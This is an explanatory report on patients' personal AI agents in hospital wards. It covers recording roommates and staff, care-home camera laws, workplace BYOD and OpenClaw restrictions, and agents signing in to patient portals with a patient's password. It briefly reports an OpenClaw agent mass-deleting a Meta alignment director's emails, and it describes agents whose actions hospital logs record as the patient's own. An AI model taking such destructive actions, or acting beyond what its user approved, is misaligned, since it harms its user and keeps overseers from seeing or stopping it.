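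When a doctor discusses a patient's bowel cancer with him behind a curtain, both know that the woman in the next bed can probably hear. Neither likes it much, but both expect her to keep it to herself. If her phone is recording, the company that supplies her AI agent also receives the conversation and may store it, and the agent can search it months later. The recording changes who holds the information and on what terms, so the fact that she could hear him anyway is a poor defence of it.

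The theory also explains why staff might accept one recording and resent another. A nurse who explains how to use an inhaler expects the patient to repeat the instructions to her daughter, and a recording serves much the same purpose. When the nurse complains about short staffing to a colleague at the next bed, she does not expect the patient's agent to add the complaint to a file.

One objection is that norms can protect people who behave badly, such as a care assistant who shouts at a confused old man and expects nobody outside the room to hear. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms should be favoured unless a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better. The purpose of a ward is to care for patients. Recording one's own instructions about medicines serves that purpose, unlike recording a roommate's diagnosis. Listening all night for signs of neglect is harder to judge,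 because it may protect the user while exposing everyone else.

Levy, Kilgour and Berridge (2019), in *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space*, apply these ideas to nursing homes. They add that privacy is interdependent: a resident who decides to monitor her own room also makes a privacy decision for her roommate, her visitors and the staff who wash her. Those people need some say of their own, which better settings for the user can't give them.

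### How US states regulate cameras in care homes

In 2011 Jean Peters and her siblings moved their mother, who was losing her memory, into an assisted living facility in Minnesota. They found bruises they couldn't explain, and complaining to the managers didn't help. So they put a cheap camera on top of her refrigerator, though they worried that the facility might evict her if staff noticed it. KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities* reports that they then saw an aide berate their mother and handle her roughly. Peters helped found a group that campaigned for a law to permit such cameras, and Minnesota passed one in 2019.

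KFF Health News counted 18 states with camera laws, and some have since widened theirs. Connecticut already allowed video and audio monitoring in nursing homes, according to Connecticut Public's *'What's going on with mom'* (2026), and Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-28* (2026) extended it to residential care homes from October 2026. Illinois will extend monitoring rights to about 28,600 more people when it adds assisted living in January 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Illinois Expands Electronic Monitoring Rights to Assisted Living and Shared Housing*. Florida law neither permitted nor prohibited the cameras, and a 2025 Florida Senate bill analysis noted that many families had resorted to hiding them.

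The Minnesota Legislature's *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities* is a good law to go through step by step because it covers audio devices as well as cameras and deals with roommates in detail.

The resident must first agree in writing. If a medical professional decides that she can't understand what monitoring involves, a representative may sign for her, but only after explaining to her who might see the recordings and asking whether she agrees. If she declines, even with a gesture, the representative can't overrule her.

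Everyone who shares the room must then sign too. Roommates can withdraw consent at any time and can attach conditions, such as no sound, no live broadcast, or no recording during medical examinations, bathing or a visit from a lawyer or partner. Before a new roommate moves in, the resident has to switch off the device until that person has signed. If the resident won't switch it off, the facility must remove it.

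In Minnesota, if a roommate refuses to allow a camera, the facility must offer to move the resident who wants it to another shared room, if one is available. She can have a private room if she pays for it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Authorized Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities Act* lets the facility offer to move either resident. Minnesota's rule seems fairer because it doesn't pressure the roommate who refused to move out.

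The facility must receive the signed form before recording starts. But a resident who reasonably fears retaliation can send the form to the state's long-term care ombudsman, who handles residents' complaints, and wait up to 14 days to tell the facility. She still needs her roommate's signature, so the roommate always knows about the camera.

The resident pays for the device and its installation, though the facility must make a reasonable effort to let her use any public Wi-Fi it offers. Her protections are strong as written. The facility may not refuse to admit her, remove her or retaliate against her over monitoring, and any contract term that takes away these rights is void. If the facility ignores an order to correct a violation, the state can fine it up to $500 per violation, which may be too small to deter a large company.

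Staff get less protection. Nobody has to ask for their consent, and their only general notice is a sign at the building's entrance. They may not tamper with the recording device. However, an employee who faces discipline because of a recording must get access to it, and people may share recordings only to address concerns about residents' health, safety or welfare.

Levy and colleagues compared the seven states that had such rules when they wrote and found that all seven required a roommate's written consent, while five barred retaliation. The states differed more on internet-connected devices. New Mexico required encryption for them, while Utah's law did not cover them. Washington let a resident record only after identifying a threat to her health, safety or property, and required a review at least every three months.

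It isn't known whether the cameras improve care. Clara Berridge, one of Levy's co-authors, told KFF Health News that supporters of the bills cite "zero research" for them. Compliance is also patchy. Several relatives said administrators had told them cameras weren't allowed but never raised the subject again, so the cameras stayed. Legislators in quite different states have agreed to give roommates a veto, but the laws don't show how often roommates use it or whether they feel free to.

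### From a care home to a hospital ward

The Minnesota Legislature's *S.F. No. 3240* (2025) would extend the same rules to hospitals, letting patients monitor their rooms if their stay lasted longer than 24 hours. The Legislature's record shows that the Senate moved the bill to another committee in April 2026 and had taken no further action by May. The bill would have covered the pneumonia patient's three-day stay, and probably her phone too. The care-home law applies to any device that records or broadcasts sound and is placed in a room to monitor the resident or what happens there. A phone left listening on a bedside table seems to fit that definition, but it is less clear whether one she switches on for a talk with her own doctor does.

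The bill copies the care-home rules in full, and some of them would work badly on a ward. If no other room is free, the facility has to look again every two weeks, but most patients have gone home by then. In a four-bed room, the user also needs signatures from all three roommates. New roommates can arrive at three in the morning, some of them sedated, which makes it hard to get their consent. If each roommate had a 70% chance of agreeing, all three would agree only about a third of the time, and the next admission could undo that agreement.

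A hospital could address much of this by treating constant listening differently from recording a single conversation. If an agent listens all day, the roommate's veto should still apply in full, and a patient who can't consent should be treated as refusing unless a representative has agreed. The user would lose something that matters, particularly if she fears neglect, but a private room or a relative at the bedside would protect her without recording anyone else. The roommate shouldn't be able to veto a recording of the user's talk with her own doctor. A feverish patient may badly need that recording, and she can hold the phone close and stop recording when the doctors turn to the next bed. Some of the roommate's words may still be recorded, so the hospital should offer a side room for sensitive conversations when it has one.

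Staff are a harder case. Care-home laws give them no veto because the recordings are often meant to catch abuse, and an abusive nurse would refuse. Most patients' agents are for more ordinary purposes, such as remembering what the doctor said. For these, a reasonable compromise would be to give staff notice at the bedside and the right to ask for a pause when the conversation isn't about the patient. A patient who suspects abuse needs something closer to Minnesota's 14-day exception, with an outside official who knows about the recording even if ward staff don't.

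People in the room also need a notice that is easier to see than a phone. In the speaker tests, the light on the Amazon and Google devices matched the companies' logs of recordings more than 96% of the time, so people in the room could usually tell when they were being recorded. A phone face down under a blanket gives no such signal. Camera glasses have a recording light, but 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling it on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for about $60. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0494* keeps a simpler safeguard, a sign at the entrance to each monitored room. A hospital could put a card at the bed, but this would depend on the patient disclosing that her agent is on.

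A care-home camera and an AI agent differ most in what happens after the recording. Hours of camera footage may go unwatched until a family suspects something. An agent can process every sentence as it arrives, link a roommate's cough to a drug the doctor mentioned, and put the guess in a message. Minnesota's form includes the type of device, but a roommate would learn very little about an app from that. He would need to know whether the app keeps the audio, which company receives it and whether the app may act on what other people say. He should also be able to choose again if an update changes any of these. Some agents may also learn to tell voices apart, and Dubois and colleagues note that Illinois requires explicit consent before a company collects a voice profile.

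Interpretation could also help the roommate. Minnesota lets people ask for the camera to be turned off during bathing or a lawyer's visit, but KFF Health News points out that residents and overstretched staff probably won't remember to do it. An agent could stop recording by itself when the doctors move to another bed. It would have to process the conversation it is supposed to ignore, so it should do this on the phone and delete the sound immediately. As with smart speakers, the threshold would be a problem, because an agent that stops too readily would miss part of the patient's own consultation, while one that stops too slowly would record the man in the next bed.

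The care-home model works least well for agents when someone withdraws consent. In Minnesota, a roommate who changes his mind can have the camera switched off, but the law doesn't require anyone to delete the existing footage, which other people may share only for limited purposes. An agent may already have put the roommate's diagnosis in a transcript, a summary and its memory of its user's stay. The hospital can't delete any of those, and the patient may not know where they all are.

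## What have employers learned from personal phones and personal agents at work?

Employers faced a similar problem when staff began reading work email on their own phones. Letting people use their own phones and laptops for work is called "bring your own device", or BYOD. The employer doesn't own the phone, which may hold client files alongside family photos and apps the employer doesn't know about. The problem came back in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China and elsewhere, and people began running it on the computers they used for work.

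### How an employer controls a phone it does not own

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual methods for securing mobile devices at work in *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (2023). NIST warns that an app on an employee's own phone may pass work information to an outside company's servers, and the same risk applies to agents.

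Employers get the most control through *enrolment* in device management. The employee installs a management app, signs in to her employer's server and accepts a profile, which sets out the powers she is giving the employer. Depending on the phone, the employer can then require a passcode, disable the camera, list the installed apps, block some of them, and lock the phone remotely.

Enrolment also lets the employer check a phone before it can reach work data. The management software checks whether the operating system is up to date and whether anyone has removed the manufacturer's built-in restrictions, and the employer can refuse a phone that fails. NIST describes escalating responses to a problem, starting with a message to the employee, then a suspension of perhaps 24 hours, and only then removing apps or erasing data.

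A *container* is a separate, encrypted area of the phone for work apps and files. The employer sets the rules inside it, such as a ban on copying and pasting into personal apps, and in some designs also holds the encryption key. NIST's *Mobile Device Security*, a practice guide to BYOD, recommends keeping work and personal information apart to protect both the employee's privacy and the employer's security.

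An employer can also manage a single app without managing the rest of the phone. This needs no enrolment, so it also works for non-employees. NIST's example is a company that gives its suppliers an app for looking up orders. This is the BYOD method closest to something a hospital could offer a patient.

Guest networks control access to the building's systems instead of controlling the phone. The host splits its network so that personal devices can reach the internet but not, say, the servers that hold medical records. *A Sociotechnical Approach to Bring-Your-Own-Device Security in Hospitals* (Wani, Mendoza and Gray, 2025) places this near the bottom of a five-level scale of hospital BYOD security, as an early step. NIST adds that a device should no longer get access to everything on the internal network just because it is connected to it.

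The last resort is a *remote wipe*, which the employer must set up before the phone receives any work data. If the phone goes missing, the employer's server sends an erase command, the management app on the phone carries it out, and the administrator's screen confirms the wipe. A full wipe erases everything, while a selective one removes only what the employer put there. NIST calls remote wiping a "fundamentally unreliable security control" when used alone, because a thief can read the data first or switch the phone off.

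### Wiped phones and workers who refused to enrol

Saman Rajaee, a salesman at the Texas company Design Tech Homes, used his own iPhone for work email, though the company had no policy on using personal devices for work. When his job ended, the company wiped the phone, deleting his personal emails, texts and photos, and he sued. According to Technology Law Source (2014), the court rejected his claim under the federal Stored Communications Act because data kept on a personal phone is not in "electronic storage" as the Act uses the term. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, advises employers to get signed authorisation to wipe a phone before putting any company data on it, and to use technology that keeps personal data separate.

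A signature would not have helped employees of Stryker, a medical technology company, when hackers attacked it in March 2026. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers seemed to have used Microsoft Intune, the company's own management tool, to send a wipe command to every connected device. An unnamed employee said that anyone with Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's contents. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that Stryker then told staff to remove its management software, Teams and other work apps from their personal devices. Anyone who takes over a management system gains the employer's power over every enrolled phone, which is a good reason for a hospital not to want that power over its patients' phones.

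Many workers had refused to enrol long before this. In a survey reported in eWEEK's *BYOD Security Issues Cause Headaches for Employees, IT Pros*, 78% of employees said they were unlikely to join a BYOD scheme if their employer could see their personal apps or location, and 64% would not join if it could wipe the phone when they left. IT Business Edge's *No One Likes BYOD Policies* reports a survey by the security company Bitglass in which 57% of employees, and even 38% of IT staff, stayed out of their company's scheme for privacy reasons. But 67% said they would take part if the employer could protect its own data and leave theirs alone.

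These surveys are old, and Bitglass was selling an alternative to full device management, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the objection has lasted. Fortune (2024) reported in December that an Apple employee had sued the company, alleging that it claims broad permission to search personal data on devices its staff use for work.

Rich Campagna of Bitglass, quoted in eWEEK's *BYOD Security Management Still an Issue for Businesses*, said that when employees objected to device management, companies all too often let them bypass it and keep their access. A company that does this doesn't know how many unmanaged phones are in use, despite its strict written policy.

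### What hospital staff did with their own phones

Staff seem to use whatever gets the work done, and some of the best figures on this come from hospitals. Kraushaar and Bohnet-Joschko (2022), in *Smartphone Use and Security Challenges in Hospitals*, surveyed 343 doctors in specialist training at German hospitals. Of these, 98.3% had used a smartphone in their clinical work in the previous six months, and only 4.5% of those users had one from their employer. About 23% regularly photographed or filmed patients with their phones. Among the 308 who used their phones to communicate professionally, 72.1% never or almost never used a messaging service designed to comply with European privacy law, and 3.2% always did.

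The doctors answered an online invitation sent through medical societies, social media and personal contacts, so keen phone users may be overrepresented. However, Australian results are similar. *BYOD usage and security behaviour of hospital clinical staff* (Wani, Mendoza and colleagues, 2022) found that 87% of the hospital clinicians surveyed used their own devices for work. About 39% used WhatsApp for clinical messages, 57% used ordinary texts, and 40% connected devices holding patient data to public hotspots. Three-quarters had received no BYOD security training or didn't know of any.

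Many of these people had no policy to break, or none that they knew of, and few were defying a ban. When emergency doctors in the UK and Ireland explained in *A survey of mHealth use from a physician perspective* why they used instant messaging and phone photography on personal devices, 22% cited convenience and 14% said their institution offered no alternative. Of the 198 doctors, 38% had used consumer messaging apps to get advice on a patient and 6% had used secure specialist apps.

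Knowing the risks of using personal phones didn't always stop people. In *Medical Students and Personal Smartphones in the Clinical Environment*, 68% of students thought that using personal phones to communicate about patients put confidentiality at risk, but 22% had still texted or emailed identifiable patient information to colleagues. Most students thought the efficiency was worth the risk.

Hospitals have been slow to respond. Wani, Mendoza and Gray asked ten managers and clinicians at a large public hospital in Victoria, Australia, to rate its BYOD security on a five-level scale, and the average was 2.04. Level two means the controls are informal, mostly manual and applied only after problems happen. Ten raters at one hospital can't represent a whole health system. But this was a major city hospital, and smaller ones probably have less money for security. A hospital at that level would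 struggle to manage its nurses' phones, and managing software on its patients' phones would be even harder.

### OpenClaw and the Chinese notices

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that lets a language model act through the user's own computer. Such an agent can reach whatever the computer can, including files, notes and emails. According to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, OpenClaw works with all the privileges its user has granted, so an agent that misbehaves can change or delete data in every connected service. Users can install add-ons called skills. When researchers discovered a campaign of malicious skills, anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish one without code review. OpenClaw has since added security scanning.

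OpenClaw's best-known accident did not involve an attacker. The Information reported that the agent began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. If this can happen to her, an ordinary user is unlikely to prevent it by being careful.

In March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter, since the notices were not public. Several organisations had to tell their superiors if they had already installed related apps, so that the apps could be checked and possibly removed. Some employees faced a ban covering office computers and personal phones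 that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.

The rule about personal phones is the most relevant to hospitals because it depends on which network the phone uses, not on who owns it. A hospital could put the same condition in its guest Wi-Fi terms. Employees and patients can both leave the network by switching to mobile data, but the bank can still discipline an employee if it finds out.

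### What Western employers did

Kevin Lin of the OpenClaw project writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) that IT departments in most organisations ban agents like OpenClaw by default. Lin was announcing a version with controls for employers, so he had a reason to present demand for it as large. But the claim is also unflattering to his own product, and it is consistent with his observation that use of always-on agents was still limited almost a year after OpenClaw's launch.

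Large Western employers that have been publicly named for restricting AI at work have restricted models more often than OpenClaw. In June 2026, Microsoft temporarily stopped its employees from using Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*, reports that Microsoft did so because Anthropic's new data retention policy raised fears that sensitive information could be exposed in Anthropic's systems. Microsoft has lawyers and plenty of bargaining power, but it still blocked the model while it had doubts about what data Anthropic would keep. A hospital has the same doubts about a patient's agent and usually has no way to resolve them.

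Employers sometimes restrict outside AI tools for reasons other than security. In *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, Hale reported in October 2026 that both companies wanted staff to move away from Claude to reduce their reliance on other companies' AI. Both also make their own AI products. A hospital that has paid for its own assistant could be similarly tempted to restrict outside agents, and patients would be right to ask whether such a rule protects them or the hospital's investment.

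Employers that want a written policy can start from the Cloud Security Alliance's *CISO Memo Template* (2026), which the industry group released in February for security chiefs to send to staff. The template covers personal AI agents that run on desktop computers and has four elements.

The memo begins with the risk. This matters because employees who think of an agent as a smarter chatbot won't see why it needs a separate rule. A hospital could tell patients in a few sentences that an agent may act on what it hears.

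Its compliance element, which covers the employer's legal duties, applies only partly to patients. A bank can tell an employee that her agent may put the bank in breach of its obligations, and she shares those obligations as part of her job. A patient doesn't share the hospital's duties to its regulators, although she may have duties of her own under recording law.

The template also points employees to approved alternatives. An employer can usually offer one because it controls the work the tool is for. A hospital could offer patients a recording app, as Alberta's health service does, but an agent supplied by the hospital is a poor substitute for the patient's own when the patient wants help disputing the hospital's bill.

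Finally, the memo states what employees must and must not do. Such requirements can include the measures that Singapore's cyber security agency recommends to organisations. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* lists these as narrow tasks and separate login details for agents, permanent logs, and human approval before anything irreversible. An employer can impose all of these on a tool it runs. A hospital can ask for them in a patient's agent but can check very few.

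### Banning, approving or containing

Nick van der Meulen, a researcher at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, argues that bans on AI tools don't stop people from using them. In MIT Sloan's *What is BYOAI?*, he says employees look for ways around a ban, such as using personal devices and accounts their employer doesn't know about. He and his colleague Barbara Wixom recommend clear guidelines, training and a set of approved tools.

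The research behind this, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI*, drew on more than 70 data and technology executives at 50 organisations between late 2023 and August 2024. Executives are not the best source on what their staff hide from them. The research also predates OpenClaw and mostly concerns tools that write text. It doesn't measure how much unapproved use a ban causes, which would require comparing similar workplaces with and without a ban.

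The hospital surveys support part of the claim, since doctors without a convenient approved tool used their own. Downer and Bhattacharya (2022), in *BYOD Security*, found less rule-breaking in a small survey of Australian workers. In that survey, 6.9% said that staff sometimes stored work data on their own devices without permission so they could finish tasks after hours, though respondents may underreport this.

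A ban can be worth having even if some people evade it. Suppose 200 employees would connect an agent to their work accounts if their employer allowed it, and 150 of them would register it when asked, leaving 50 hidden agents. If a ban persuades the 150 to give up their agents and the other 50 carry on, the number of hidden agents stays at 50, but the total falls from 200 to 50. The ban backfires if many of the 150 keep using their agents secretly, or if people become too frightened to report an accident. The MIT argument is therefore stronger for chatbots, which are useful to nearly everyone and do limited damage, than for an agent that can empty an inbox.

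Blocking also works only on equipment the employer controls. Jason Martin, whose company Permiso Security sells tools for this problem, says in IT Brew's *Shadow AI and personal devices could create network insecurity* that organisations can control access on work devices but find it difficult on personal ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, Walt Powell of the technology seller CDW says that OpenClaw is probably already in use wherever an employer allows AI experiments, often because developers installed it without a formal review. Powell is making an informed guess and his company sells security services, but an employer would see little sign of free software installed on an employee's own laptop.

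An approved tool has to be good enough that people choose to use it. Wani, Mendoza and Gray describe a middle stage of hospital security when secure messaging exists but hardly anyone uses it, because it is awkward and poorly connected to other systems. Managers seem to matter too. In the German survey, doctors whose supervisors supported them and whose hospitals talked to them about information security were more careful in choosing medical apps. But the survey was taken at one time, so it can't show that the support made them more careful.

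Containment lets the agent run where it can do less harm. Security Risk Advisors' *A CISO's Guide to OpenClaw* includes an option to allow the agent only on an isolated machine, with its own tightly limited accounts and no direct access to company passwords on employees' computers. Genspark, a start-up, rents each customer a virtual computer in the cloud for $80 or $140 a month. If the agent downloads malicious software, the customer can wipe the computer and start again.

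This protects the computer well, but it would not have protected Yue's inbox, because an agent with permission to delete emails can delete them from an isolated computer too. To contain that kind of mistake, an employer has to either limit what the agent's account can do or have a person approve each deletion. The employer also has to be able to stop the agent quickly. TechTarget cites Cloud Security Alliance figures in which about 58% of organisations said they monitored their AI agents but only 37% said they could stop them.

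The best policy for employers is probably to ban personal agents from the most sensitive systems, offer a decent approved agent for ordinary work, and run experiments in isolation. All three measures depend on the employer controlling the accounts and having some authority over the people who use them.

### The guest who brings a notetaker

The nearest workplace equivalent to a visitor's agent is the AI notetaker that an outside guest brings to a meeting. When a client, supplier or job applicant joins a video call, software from a company such as Otter or Fireflies may join too, record the conversation and write a summary. The guest chose the software, and the employer hosting the call has no contract with its maker.

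The guest usually links the notetaker to her calendar, where it finds the meeting link. It joins as an extra participant, under a name that includes "notetaker" or something similar, and can join even if she doesn't. People who read the list of participants will see it, and some notetakers also post a message in the chat. Other products record the sound from the guest's own computer and never appear in the list, so the other participants learn about them only if she tells them.

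The organiser of a call can quite easily exclude a visible notetaker by leaving it in the virtual waiting room or removing it, and the guest can stay. A hospital can't do the same with a phone on a bedside table, which resembles an invisible notetaker.

People who never chose an AI notetaker have begun to sue its provider instead of the person who used it. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, filed a proposed class action against the company in federal court in California after its notetaker recorded a Zoom call he was on. He alleges that Otter did not get his consent, used recordings to train its software, and left its customers to ask other people for permission. A lawsuit filed in Illinois that December accuses Fireflies of collecting meeting participants' voiceprints without the written consent that state law requires.

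A difficult legal question in cases like these is whether the notetaker is the guest's own tool, like a tape recorder, or a separate company listening in. Some California judges have asked whether the company is able to use the recording for its own purposes. If courts generally took that approach, a notetaker that kept everything on the guest's device would be legally safer than one whose maker trains its models on the audio. Hospitals could draw the same distinction in their rules without waiting for the courts.

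Employers' rules mostly apply to their own staff. Harvard University, for example, has advised its community against using unapproved AI meeting assistants. Such a rule can't bind an outside guest, but it can guide the employee running the meeting when a notetaker tries to join. Instructions to ward staff about patients' agents would work the same way.

### Which lessons carry over to visitors

An employer can require staff to enrol their phones before they read work email at home. *Hospital Bring-Your-Own-Device Security Challenges and Solutions* recommends that hospital staff also sign a user agreement that sets out penalties for breaking the rules. But a hospital can't reasonably refuse to treat patients who won't let it manage their phones. In one survey, more than half of employees stayed out of bring-your-own-device schemes to protect their privacy. Patients have even more reason to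 refuse, since they would be showing a hospital everything on their phones for a three-day stay.

Ownership of the data also differs. An employer puts its own files in the container and can fairly delete them when the employee leaves. The patient's blood results are about her, and she is entitled to keep a copy. The hospital has a much better case for deleting what her agent recorded about her roommate, but that recording is stored outside any system the hospital manages.

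The methods that carry over best don't require the visitor to hand over control. A guest network works whether or not the hospital knows that an agent is running. Managing a single app could also work, if the hospital offers patients something useful through it. *Investigating nurses' acceptance of patients' bring your own device implementation* describes hospital wards where patients used their own devices with a system the hospital had developed. After nine months, the 18 nurses on those wards gave it average scores above 3.95 out of 5 on every question. The pilot was small and involved no agents, but it suggests that staff can welcome patients' devices when the devices reduce their workload.

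A secure phone can still run a harmful agent. The BYOD checks confirm that a phone has a passcode, current software and no forbidden apps. But as happened with Yue's inbox, an agent can delete hundreds of emails from a secure device using permissions its owner gave it. On a ward, the patient's phone could pass every NIST check while her agent sent a nurse six messages about the same blood test.

Some agents also don't need the phone. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists several ways that employees' agents get into company systems, including permission granted from one cloud service to another and passwords saved in a browser that the agent controls. An agent that runs on its provider's servers may reach the hospital's portal while the patient's phone is switched off. The hospital could inspect the phone and find nothing wrong, because the agent gets its access through the patient's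 account.

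## May an agent use a hospital's patient portal as if it were the patient?

In the United States, a patient has a clear right to get her records through an app she chooses, but no clear right to let software sign in to the hospital's portal as if it were her. The pneumonia patient's assistant read a blood result, messaged the care team and questioned a bill. An approved app could have read the result but probably couldn't have sent the message or questioned the bill, so the assistant would almost certainly have needed her password to do all three.

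### An approved app reads the record

An approved app gets the patient's record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that lets different companies' software exchange health data. Approval means little more than that the developer has registered the app with the maker of the hospital's record system and the patient has agreed to connect it, so the app's advice may not have been tested.

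The patient picks her hospital from a list in the app, which sends her to the hospital's own sign-in page. She signs in there, so the app never receives her password. The hospital then shows a consent screen with the app's name and the kinds of data it is requesting, such as medicines and lab results. If she agrees, the hospital's server gives the app a *token*, a long string of characters that gives it temporary access to those data.

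The token usually expires within about an hour. For a longer connection, the server issues a second token, which the app uses to replace the first when it expires, without asking the patient to sign in again. Federal certification rules require this second token to last at least three months for apps that can store it securely. If the patient disconnects the app, the record system must cut it off within an hour, and her own sign-in keeps working.

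The app can read a standard set of data that includes diagnoses, medicines, allergies, lab results, vital signs and clinical notes. The set leaves out some of what she sees in the portal, such as billing statements and her messages with doctors, though a hospital may choose to offer more. The app generally can't add or change data. Some record systems accept a few kinds of data from apps, but certification requires only read access. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office that runs the certification programme, describes moving beyond read-only access as an aim for later rules.

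The consent screen may protect patients less than it seems to. A speaker on The Information Exchange, a health-data podcast, predicted that patients will treat it like a cookie banner, accepting everything and sharing their whole record. Most probably will. But a patient who accepts everything has still only let the app read her record, and she can disconnect it later.

Large AI companies now use this kind of connection. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, announced on 7 January 2026, lets users in the US connect their medical records through b.well, a company that gathers records from many hospitals. Anthropic introduced record connections for Claude the same month. In *The End of the Standalone PHR*, the health-data consultant Brendan Keeler (2026) argues that putting records into a product people already use matters more than any new health app could. A PHR, or personal health record, is an app in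 which patients were supposed to collect their own data.

A user of these products can ask why her kidney value has risen and get an answer based on her own results, but the record connection doesn't let the chatbot reply to her doctor. People can also give records to agents they set up themselves. *OpenClaw Meets Healthcare*, by a blogger called evestel, describes a personal OpenClaw agent that works from downloads of the owner's hospital record and insurance data. This keeps the agent out of the portal, but the agent can't see a new result until the next download.

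### A relative signs in with a proxy account

A proxy account gives a relative or carer a separate username and password for the patient's record. To set one up, the patient usually fills in a form or sends an invitation through the portal. If a daughter has a proxy account for her mother's record, the hospital can see which of them sent a message, and it can close the daughter's account without affecting the mother's.

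Many hospitals have nevertheless told families to share a password. *Security and Privacy Risks Associated With Adult Patient Portal Accounts in US Hospitals* (Latulipe, Mazumder and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of staff at 102 hospitals. Of these hospitals, 69 offered proxy accounts to carers of adult patients. Staff at 42 of the 94 hospitals asked about password sharing (45%) endorsed it.

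Only 13 of the 69 hospitals that offered proxy accounts let patients restrict the kinds of information a proxy could see. At the other 56, a woman who wanted her son to manage her appointments might have had to let him read about her psychiatric treatment too.

The survey is limited because the person who answers a hospital's phone may not know its policy, portals have changed since 2018, and the researchers measured what staff advised, not how many families shared passwords. Even so, a hospital will find it awkward to tell patients that nobody else may use their passwords if its own staff have been recommending that patients share them.

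Proxy accounts are meant for people, so an agent can't normally get one. An agent could use the daughter's proxy login, but the hospital's log would then record the agent's activity as hers. For a quick second opinion, the patient may not need a proxy. UVM Health's *MyChart Features* lists an option to grant one-time access to the health information the patient sees in the portal.

### An agent signs in with the patient's password

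A connector released in March 2026 lets OpenClaw use MyChart, the patient portal made by Epic, the largest supplier of record systems to US hospitals. The user installs it on her own computer and gives it her hospital's address, her username and her password. The makers' description on Pkg Stats' *openclaw-mychart*, a page from a site that catalogues software packages, lists more than 35 functions.

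Most of the functions the makers list only let the agent read information. It can look up medicines, lab results, scans, visit notes, vaccinations, upcoming appointments, message threads and bills. But it can also send a message to a clinician and request a prescription refill, which approved apps generally can't do. The list comes from the makers, and it doesn't show how reliably the functions work or how many patients use them.

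The makers say that the software runs on the user's machine and that her login details never leave it. That is safer than giving her password to a company that stores thousands of them. But her medical information does leave the machine if her OpenClaw agent relies on a language model in the cloud, as many do, because the model's provider receives whatever the agent sends it. Anyone may inspect the code and use it personally, but companies need the makers' permission to use it commercially.

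Others have built similar tools. OpenKP, a connector for patients of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, has 17 functions that read and two that write. One of the two requests mail-order refills and shows the user a preview first, a sensible precaution because a mistaken request takes up staff time and might bring the wrong drug. The health-technology news site HIStalk reported that a Reddit user announced a connector for reading and writing MyChart records through Claude, then deleted the post.

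An agent can request a refill but can't dispense the drug, which limits the risk. Cleveland Clinic's portal alerts the patient if a prescription has expired or needs a clinician's approval, so a person still makes some of the decisions. But a clinician who approves dozens of routine refills a day presumably assumes that each patient asked for the refill and is still taking the drug. An agent working from an old medicines list could request a drug the patient stopped taking a month ago.

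### What the hospital loses when they look alike

If an agent logs in with a patient's password, the hospital's computers record everything it does as hers. Suppose her doctor receives a message saying that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. She may have written it, or her agent may have inferred it from a missed refill. The doctor would want to know which before changing her treatment, but the log would show her as the author in either case.

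UVM Health lets patients check who last accessed their records, which helps them discover a snooping employee or a former husband who still knows the password. This check works badly when an agent signs in under the patient's name every few hours. The hospital's security team also has trouble telling the agent from a thief with a stolen password, who may likewise use software from an unfamiliar computer at an odd time of night.

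Families who share passwords had already made portal logs less reliable, and agents are making the problem worse. A son who signs in as his mother probably reads a page or two and knows whether she is still taking her tablets, but an agent can read ten years of notes in a few minutes and send messages while everyone is asleep.

The second loss is the hospital's ability to limit what the agent can access. A token can open only lab results, but a password opens everything the patient can reach. If she wants help only with refills, the hospital can't restrict the agent to that. She can tell the agent not to open her messages, and the connector may have settings for this, but both depend on software that the hospital doesn't control and that may misread an instruction.

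A patient who gives an agent her portal password may also give it access to other people's records. Cleveland Clinic promotes MyChart as a way to manage a family's health as well as one's own, and a woman with proxy access to her father's record typically reaches it from her own account. He agreed to let her see the record but may not know about her agent, which makes him a bystander even though he isn't visiting the hospital.

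When an agent logs in with the patient's password, the hospital also can't stop the agent without locking out the patient. If the agent sends 40 messages in an hour, the hospital can lock the account, but then the patient can't see her results or appointments, perhaps in the middle of cancer treatment. The hospital can make her change the password, but she will probably give the agent the new one so it can keep requesting her refills. If the agent's app used a token instead, the hospital could cut off the app and leave her account alone.

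### What US and European law gives the patient

HIPAA already gives patients a right to copies of their records. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services strengthened that right with a rule that gives hospitals 15 days to answer a request, down from 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rule took almost six years to go from proposal to final text, by the calculation in Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026). It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from GAO, the federal audit office. Hospitals then have another 180 days to comply, so patients may not notice much change until mid-July.

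The rule also names personal health apps as a way to receive records. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, describes these as apps that the consumer directs and that no healthcare organisation or its contractor manages. An OpenClaw agent could plausibly qualify. But the right covers only receiving electronic information that the hospital can produce in the form the app needs, not sending messages or requesting drugs. A hospital can meet this obligation by delivering the record through FHIR, without letting any software sign in as the patient.

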